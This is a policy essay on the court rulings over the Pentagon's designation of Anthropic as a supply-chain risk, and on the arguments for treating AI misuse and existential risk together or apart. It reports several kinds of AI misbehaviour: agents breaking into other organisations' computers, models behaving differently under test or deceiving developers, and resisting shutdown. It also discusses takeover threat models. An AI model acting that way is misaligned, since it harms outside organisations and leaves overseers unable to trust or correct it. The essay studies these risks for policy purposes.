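Two courts reached different results because the department had used two laws. On 27 August the district court in California set aside the first designation. The law used for it deals with sabotage by an "adversary", and the judge found that Anthropic was not one. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought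 the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts and warning that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the military version after delivery. The majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for the government, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

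Both sides used the unpredictability of AI to support their positions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas raised the concern that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They took this as a reason to let the military reject a supplier it did not trust, whereas Amodei had taken much the same fact as a reason to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. If the judges' concern is sound, it applies equally to whichever company replaces Anthropic.

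Warnings about catastrophe entered the case late, and from the Pentagon's side. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full appeals court not to reconsider the ruling and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world. A company that warns the public about its technology may have those warnings used against it in court, which could discourage other suppliers from being as frank.

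On 13 October Anthropic asked for the rehearing, and the government opposed it on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

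## What are the arguments for treating misuse and existential risk together?

One argument for treating misuse and existential risk together is that they involve much the same technology, even when the aims behind them have little in common. In 2025 and 2026, for example, criminals used Claude for extortion, the US military used it for classified work, and Claude models broke into three organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. The other arguments are that some measures work against both, that misuse might itself lead to an existential catastrophe, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do now.

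### A common cause

An AI system that can find software flaws, plan ahead and work unsupervised is useful to a criminal, and the same abilities would help it if it escaped its developer's control. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in *Science*, warned that more capable and autonomous AI could soon amplify the risks of both malicious use and an irreversible loss of control. If so, a government that tracks what the best models can do will learn something about both risks.

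Competition may be another shared cause. Gladstone AI, which the US government commissioned to study the risks, called rivalry among the leading laboratories a key driver of them, according to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024). A company in a hurry may do less to stop malicious customers and less to check whether its model has learned the wrong aims.

The argument depends on the dangerous abilities developing together, but they do not always do so. A specialised model trained on DNA could help someone design a weapon even if it could not plan or act. Biden's executive order accounted for this by setting a much lower reporting threshold for biological models.

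A more serious objection is that preventing the two dangers requires opposite behaviour from a model. Criminals want a model that follows instructions, whereas a system that escapes control has usually stopped following them. Making a model perfectly obedient would do much to prevent loss of control, but it would also give criminals a reliable tool. A model trained to refuse harmful requests must sometimes go against its user's wishes. The federal appeals court in Washington decided that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse such requests.

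Supporters of the common-cause argument can reply that a model's obedience affects who directs an ability, but not how much damage the ability can do. A model that cannot break into a power station's computers is no threat to them, whoever controls it. This is a good reason to monitor capabilities for both dangers at once, but a weaker reason to expect a single remedy, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability must still decide how far to restrict its customers and how far to restrict the model.

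### Shared measures

*Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends a set of measures against both misuse and existential risk, including model testing, security against theft, incident reporting and preparation for emergencies. The federation is a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs. The report draws on workshops with more than 300 people. The Future of Life Institute paid for the work, though the report states that the views are the authors' own.

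Testing is the measure that people most often describe as shared, but it covers several quite different tests:

| What testers examine | What they learn about misuse | What they learn about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Whether the model could help a criminal break into computers | Whether it could break out of the computers meant to contain it |
| Long tasks without human help | How much of an attack a criminal could delegate | How much a system could do before it needed people |
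| Knowledge of pathogens | Whether a novice could get useful advice | Little, unless the system could also get people or robots to do the laboratory work |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Whether safeguards stop an ordinary user | Almost nothing |
| Self-copying and resistance to shutdown | Little, except about malware that spreads itself | Whether people could stop the system |
| Deliberately poor performance on tests | Whether testers can believe their other results | The same, and whether the model deceives its developers |

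Misuse and existential risk overlap most clearly in hacking and in long tasks that a model completes without help. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests has much less in common with testing whether it resists shutdown, so an agency could do one well for years and learn very little about the other.

The last row matters to both sides. The Federation of American Scientists reports growing evidence that models behave differently when they are being tested. An official who cares only about biological weapons should worry about this too, since a model that concealed its knowledge of pathogens would appear safe. The Federation also warns that a high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help someone do harmful laboratory work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, people with chatbots did no better overall than people without them.

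Security against theft also helps with both dangers, though not equally. Claims Journal reported that Gladstone AI named weak security at the leading laboratories as one of its two main concerns, because somebody might steal an advanced system. The thief could then use the model without the developer's monitoring. A strict limit on how much data can leave a data centre would obstruct both a thief and a model trying to copy itself elsewhere. Background checks on employees would stop some thieves but not a model, which is already inside the data centre and may have permission to use its computers.

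Emergency planning for the two risks overlaps most in helping victims, who need much the same help whether a gang or an uncontrolled AI agent attacked them. But police can arrest a gang, while stopping the agent might require shutting down computers owned by several companies in several countries. Emergency plans would also be useless after extinction, and the Federation of American Scientists itself says that resilience does not excuse failing to prevent risks earlier.

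Sceptics can object that an agency with a limited budget will choose the version of each measure that suits the danger it already takes seriously. Howard Lutnick encouraged this when he asked the American center for AI standards to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first.

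Testing for misuse and testing for existential risk require much of the same resources. A government needs staff who understand the models, secure computers, and the companies' permission to look inside the models. Once it has these, adding another kind of test is comparatively cheap. Britain's AI Security Institute still tests whether models can act without human help, even though ministers mostly talk about criminals. An agency that starts with misuse can therefore prepare for loss of control, but only if somebody makes sure it tests for that too.

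### Could misuse lead to an existential catastrophe?

Misuse might cause an existential catastrophe or make one more likely, even if the two dangers needed entirely different tests and safeguards. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined the most direct way this could happen. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his three-person team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

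- **Nuclear war:** launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Disease:** a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves.
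- **Climate:** ordinary global warming would not cause extinction. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and that is less than the weight of plastic that people make each year.

The last scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis, although the team found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). In all three scenarios, an AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to keep running without people, and be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

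The RAND team wrote that extinction was implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and a person could supply that intent. A group that wanted everyone dead would need only a capable and obedient AI, not a misaligned one. But the AI would have to finish the task after the group's members had died, so in this extreme case misuse and loss of control require almost the same kind of AI. Few terrorists want extinction, however, because most have political aims that depend on people surviving.

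RAND studied only extinction, which is narrower than existential risk. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control would need neither advanced technology nor speed, because it could order some people to kill others and take as long as it liked. This is a reasonable criticism of a study about particular weapons, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the step sceptics find hardest to believe.

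#### Weakening society first

Misuse could also make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. Toby Ord calls a situation an "existential risk factor" if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could lead countries to build and use weapons that might. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) suggested that AI was already having such effects. They wrote a few months before ChatGPT's release, so their argument did not depend on anything like today's systems.

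One of their examples is a race between countries to develop AI, which could make governments less willing to cooperate, tempt them to neglect safety and encourage them to build autonomous weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that arms races and miscalculation involving AI make people more likely to do so.

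Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that such paths are plausible, but they offer a hypothesis rather than a measurement. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so they cannot say whether AI raises existential risk overall. If a nuclear war would leave survivors, as RAND's findings suggest, AI that makes such a war more likely adds little to the risk of extinction by that route alone. It could add more to the risk of permanent collapse. The RAND team acknowledged, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that a small surviving population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

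The philosopher Adam Bales extends the idea to several crises at once in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make each other much worse, and that together they could cause an existential catastrophe. He starts from assumptions that someone who dismisses talk of superintelligence could accept: humans still run the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has unlimited ambitions.

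Suppose criminals use AI to attack hospitals and power grids, while propagandists use it to persuade the public that every official warning is a lie. Repairing the damage takes up money and staff, as the Covid pandemic did in Britain, and people who no longer trust the authorities ignore their advice. A third crisis would then do more harm than it would alone. One possible result, according to Bales, is that an AI system seizes power. A divided and exhausted society would be less likely to notice or resist, so the system could be less capable than it would need to be against a healthy society.

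Bales also describes a quieter route, in which organisations hand over decisions to AI because their competitors do. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* uses the category "decay" for structural failures that make extinction more likely without a single destructive war or a dramatic takeover.

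Bales calls these pathways speculative and aims only to show that they deserve attention. He sets aside ways AI might help, such as by improving defences against hacking, and mentions in a note that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation and so reduce other harms. The events of 2026 partly support that possibility. After AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, Britain funded a unit to investigate rogue agents and American companies promised to accept outside audits. But these crises were fairly small and did not damage anyone's ability to respond.

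#### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom goes further than Bales, because in his main scenario a single invention is enough to cause a catastrophe. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and a few of the people who learned it would have destroyed cities. Humanity escaped this only because nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are hard to make.

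Bostrom's hypothesis, published in 2019, is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless the world changes in important ways. In the world as he describes it, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and their deaths would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes.

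Nick Bostrom regards the truth of his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, AI may not be the invention that makes mass destruction easy. AI could instead make an existing danger easier to exploit, for example by giving amateurs the practical skills that biological weapons require. His thought experiment does show that if mass destruction became easy enough, human malice could devastate civilisation without any machine having aims of its own. The protections he proposes include surveillance on a scale that could threaten freedom.

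#### New risks or old ones?

The Federation of American Scientists makes a broader case for connecting the dangers, based on an 18-month project on nuclear weapons, biology, hacking and military AI. *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and how they interact, and "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk". On this view, a health ministry that plans for engineered diseases would already be doing part of the work on AI risk.

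In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists uses a formula from national security in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. AI could increase all three by making attackers more capable, making important systems harder to understand, and leaving less time to respond. If it doubled each, the risk would be eight times as large. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than for calculating the risk.

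The formula also fits loss of control less well than terrorism. A terrorist group is a threat however well its target is protected. With a very powerful AI system, as the report acknowledges, poor oversight could itself create the threat. The Federation of American Scientists' briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, says that AI systems "may also present new risks" and might not be controllable. A government that only divided AI among its existing departments could leave any new risks with no department responsible for them.

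The main objection to these causal arguments is that they depend on too many steps. If a path to catastrophe has four independent steps, each with a one in ten chance, the chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. According to a RAND newsletter, RAND researchers described six ways AI could cause a major war in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and argued that it probably won't.

Bales would reply that the steps are not independent, because each crisis makes the next more likely. That could greatly raise the probability of the whole chain, but nobody knows by how much. A better reply is that many of the early steps are worth preventing anyway. Protecting hospitals from hackers would save lives even if the rest of the chain never happened. But this reasoning can make almost any problem look existential. Bales's list includes unemployment and inequality, and a minister who had to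 treat everything on it as a threat to humanity would have no way to set priorities.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People are unlikely to settle the dispute over existential risk soon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may be estimating different things, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

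In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that researchers focused on near-term AI problems, such as biased algorithms, and those focused on long-term ones cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. People agree on a practical measure and set aside their reasons for wanting it. Stix and Maas argue that this makes sense when the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies supported in 1948. The idea applies just as well to an official who fears terrorists and another who fears runaway AI.

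Their argument also assumes that a united group has more influence than a divided one. They cite the scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and contrast them with nanotechnology researchers, whose public quarrels in the early 2000s may have weakened their influence on policy. These cases are suggestive, but the arms-control scientists shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked as well as a policy goal. Officials who disagree about AI have no comparable shared understanding.

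Incident reporting is a good test of the idea. It meets both of Stix and Maas's conditions, because the disagreement about extinction is hard to resolve and incidents are already happening. People with different views of AI can also support it for different reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' briefing distinguishes people who think AI is mostly hype, people who see it as a powerful but normal technology, and people who expect superintelligence. The first group could use incident reports to expose products that don't work, the second could learn from failures, as airlines do, and the third could look for early signs that systems are escaping control. The Federation recommends incident reporting both as a rule for the most capable systems and as preparation for emergencies.

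The agreement has been enough to produce reporting rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and legislators did not have to decide whether misuse or existential risk was the greater danger.

Policymakers agree less consistently on what counts as an incident. California's law, for example, makes it easier for a loss of control to qualify than for a criminal attack. People concerned with misuse and people concerned with loss of control may also want different things done with a report. Police officers might want to keep an attacker's method secret so that nobody copies it. Researchers who worry about misalignment might want every other developer to see the records, in case those developers' models do the same thing. If a report shows that a model deceived its developer, one official may want the fault repaired while another wants training to stop.

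Another worry is that an agreement that omits people's reasons will gradually favour the more popular ones. In May 2026 Dean Ball and a co-author from the other party, who had worked on AI policy under different presidents, wrote in the *New York Times* that AI posed "immediate risks to national security" (quoted in Currier 2026). National security is easier to agree on than extinction, but framing the issue that way can leave out loss of control, as the four senators' 2024 framework did by covering only weapons and cyberattacks.

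Supporters of joint measures can guard against this by writing both dangers into the text, as California and the EU have done. Incident reports could also help resolve the original disagreement. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that officials ask what evidence would change their minds, and whether it will arrive in time to act. A few years of detailed reports would show how often people direct AI attacks and how often the systems go beyond their instructions. The reports would be less useful for judging the risk of extinction, because the most serious incident might come without smaller ones before it.

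## What are the arguments for treating them apart?

Some critics want governments to stop discussing extinction alongside the harms AI already causes, because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Others take both dangers seriously but argue that they have different causes, are supported by different evidence or justify different government powers.

### The distraction argument

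In May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that focusing on "long-term imagined risks" did "a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI was already affecting. *Nature*'s editors made a similar case that June, telling readers in a headline to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

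According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors had two main complaints about doomsday talk. The first was that it encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, at the expense of people with other expertise.

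Vice-President Kamala Harris made the argument more gently in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit. She described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reports that most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met separately at the British Library because the organisers had not invited them. Many campaigners believed that powerful companies had taken over the subject of AI safety.

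Nobody meant to harm the man in Harris's example, and his insurer could correct the algorithm at any time, so his case involves neither misuse nor loss of control. Most people who make the distraction argument are concerned about harms like this, along with bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Their argument therefore doesn't support putting terrorism first, because a government preoccupied with terrorism could neglect these harms as easily as one preoccupied with existential risk. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, for example, the institute took on crime and dropped bias.

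Some technology executives have also argued that doomsday talk distracts from current problems, which complicates the claim that such talk suits their companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of futuristic predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument into premises and found most of them poorly supported. They saw no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as the most extreme risks. They also cited the California governor's veto of an earlier bill on catastrophic risk, though that evidence dated quickly, because the state passed SB 53 eight months after their paper appeared. They did accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material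 from training data, for instance, might do nothing about a system with the wrong goals. (One of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

#### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) accused *Nature*'s editors of ignoring the basic safety rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

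Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it at about one in 100. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone.

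People who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI therefore need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it. Price argues that the editors could not have had enough expertise to rule it out, given that leading researchers disagreed. He does not claim that AI will cause extinction.

An obvious objection is that this rule would let anybody stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that the problem does not arise here, because the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But the shuttle engineers were worried about a particular part at a particular temperature, and nobody can point to an equivalent part in a future AI system. Price concedes that the link between the experts and the danger is less direct for AI.

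His rule is a good reason not to dismiss existential risk, but it doesn't show that governments should deal with that risk through the same laws and agencies as misuse. The rule also applies to engineered pandemics.

Price would prefer governments to work on both short-term and long-term risks, as would Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, go further and call the competition between AI safety and other priorities a "false appearance of scarcity". That is too optimistic about government, because budgets can sometimes grow to cover a new problem but the time available to ministers and parliaments can't.

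### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

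The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses.

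Reading about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If it also distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. "Clear" means the result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

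| Question about immediate harms | First result | Result in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (scale of 1 to 5) | Up 0.18, clear | Up 0.12, not clear |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not clear | Up 0.07, not clear |
| How significant would they be? (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, not clear |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They also thought the two would be about equally significant if they happened, which is strange if they took the question literally. Their answers may reflect how real a danger felt rather than how many people it would hurt.

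These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. But they measured public concern, not how governments allocate money or time. A participant could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a finance ministry that funds work on one has less money for the other. The researchers also did not test the effect of years of repeated coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems.

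The evidence about governments is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found that organisations working on AI ethics were still getting funding and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. But British ministers disbanded two advisory bodies on AI's wider benefits while building up the AI Safety Institute. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that one decision caused the other. A proper test would compare how officials in several countries divided their budgets and working hours before and after extinction became a political issue.

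Talk of extinction might also be a poor way to get the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily relate the danger to themselves. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, examples that do not include terrorism.

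### Different causes

Misuse involves a culprit whom the police can watch, threaten with punishment and prosecute, and these measures depend on that person having something to lose. Misalignment is a fault in the system itself, and a developer's threat to shut a model down might only lead it to hide what it was doing.

Misuse and misalignment call for different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes to counter misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from malicious people. For misalignment, it proposes learning why a system acts as it does, so that people can supervise it, and securing the environments it acts in.

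In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider the conflict between obedience and misuse in an extreme case, that of a hypothetical AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. If it were misaligned, it would have a reason to take control from people who might interfere, because power, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal (instrumental convergence).

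If the makers of an AI system solved the alignment problem, its owner could use it to rule a country, or the world. A would-be dictator could not depend on a misaligned system, so this kind of catastrophe could happen only if alignment had worked at least fairly well.

Philosophers dispute the first half of the argument. Some object that a system could usually reach its goal with moderate power, and that overthrowing humanity would take a lot of effort and be unnecessary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it would not take much effort for an AI far more capable than people, and that some goals have no natural limit, since a system told to maximise something could always use more resources. They admit that this is partly speculation and would need extensive evidence to establish.

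They also think the conflict between the two dangers is a matter of degree. Many current alignment methods plausibly make misuse easier, but others need not. They recommend making systems more robust, using technical controls that work even if a system is not aligned, and above all improving governance. A government that kept the two problems entirely apart might therefore fund alignment research without asking who would control the aligned systems.

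The distinction between a culprit and a fault is less clear in practice. Threats of prosecution do little to deter a suicide bomber or a foreign intelligence service, and people are also responsible for faulty systems. The law can't punish a model, but it can influence the developer, because a company that ignores warnings about its model can be fined or sued.

Some sceptics conclude that human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice lie behind every possible AI catastrophe. If so, governments could concentrate on those failings and spend little on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "argument from human frailty". They reply that if every mistake counts as a human failing, the claim is true but gives no guidance. Someone would still have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

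### Different evidence

An invented example shows how much depends on the evidence. A country compares two dangers by their expected deaths, meaning the chance of each event in a given year multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

| Invented danger | Chance each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Extinction, higher guess | 0.01% | 8 billion | 800,000 |
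| Extinction, lower guess | One in a billion | 8 billion | 8 |

Extinction is 80,000 times as important as the attack on the higher guess, and slightly less important on the lower one. The two are equally important if the chance of extinction is one in 800 million, and nobody can measure whether the real chance is higher or lower. Extinction would matter even more if the count included people who would otherwise have been born later.

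The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use probability estimates of AI existential risk at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters can base these estimates only on personal judgement. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have seen thousands of small ones hit and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

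Those judgements vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and forecasters with good records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

Past success doesn't show whom to trust either, because accuracy in ordinary forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that, under one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better.

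Even the sceptical forecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent would dominate the invented example. Spread evenly up to 2100, it is about 0.005 per cent a year, or almost 400,000 expected deaths annually. An official who accepts this method will therefore rank extinction far above most other dangers, while one who rejects it has no figure to compare. But refusing to use a number does not mean treating the risk as zero. Price points out that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

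Sorting these risks by evidence would not separate misuse from loss of control very neatly. An engineered pandemic would be misuse, but the evidence for that risk resembles the evidence for extinction more than the evidence for fraud.

Another argument for leaving existential risk until later is that people will get a chance to intervene. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would simply turn the computers off. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence that people would intervene than that they would notice, since people stopped the agents but OpenAI was slow to notice that the agents were its own. By 2023 Schmidt himself regarded AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

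### What each side fears

People who work on practical security worry that talk of extinction will discredit them. If an expert warns a minister about both a hacked power station and machines taking over the world, the minister may find the second warning absurd and stop listening to the first. Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

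Attention to existential risk could certainly draw concern away from immediate harms, but there is little evidence that it often does. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who had read about existential risk were, if anything, slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause immediate harms. But the participants were members of the public, and ministers may react differently when someone is also asking them for funding.

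People who fear loss of control have the opposite complaint, that security agencies will keep working on the threats they already know how to handle and drop the unfamiliar one. The four senators' framework of 2024 and the Justice Department's task force of 2026 both fit. Britain's institute is a partial counterexample, because it kept studying loss of control after it changed its name.

An office responsible only for loss of control could not neglect it in favour of terrorism, but its budget would be easy to cut in a year without incidents. An office that also caught criminals would have results to show. Stix and Maas warn that if experts quarrel in public, policymakers may treat them as competing interest groups rather than as a source of advice.

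### Exceptional powers

Civil libertarians have a different reason to be wary of combining the dangers. If a government says that humanity's survival is at stake, almost any restriction can look proportionate. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, for example, leads him to consider surveillance of nearly everybody.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their objection on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Officials who restrict what people may do with AI owe them an explanation, particularly if the restrictions burden some people much more than others. A probability that nobody can justify is not an adequate explanation. The principle is attractive, but applied strictly, it would rule out acting on any serious danger that experts dispute.

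Fear of terrorism has a longer record than fear of AI of producing government powers that endanger civil liberties. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Act did not authorise this. Dropping all mention of extinction would therefore not remove that danger.

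Governments can also use an existing power for a new purpose. Biden used the Defense Production Act to obtain safety reports, and Hegseth threatened to use the same law against Anthropic.

The best civil-liberties argument for treating the two dangers apart is that looking for misuse can intrude on far more people than checking for misalignment. To catch people misusing AI, a company or the police may have to examine the conversations of millions of customers, nearly all of them innocent, whereas inspectors checking for misalignment mostly need access to a few developers and their models. A government that treats the two as one danger can use the stakes of misalignment to justify intrusions meant for catching misuse. A law that names the danger each power is meant to address would make this harder, as would an expiry date on the power.

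### The wrong labels

People who separate the dangers often call misuse "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that these labels combine four different questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the concern involve today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** would the effects be immediate or far in the future?
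- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

Each answer is a matter of degree, and none determines the others. Today's systems could have very long-lasting effects, for example if people gradually stopped expecting privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that because such problems fit neither label, researchers neglect them.

The labels also lead people to answer claims the other side hasn't made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was not a threat, citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's warnings did not depend on it arriving soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

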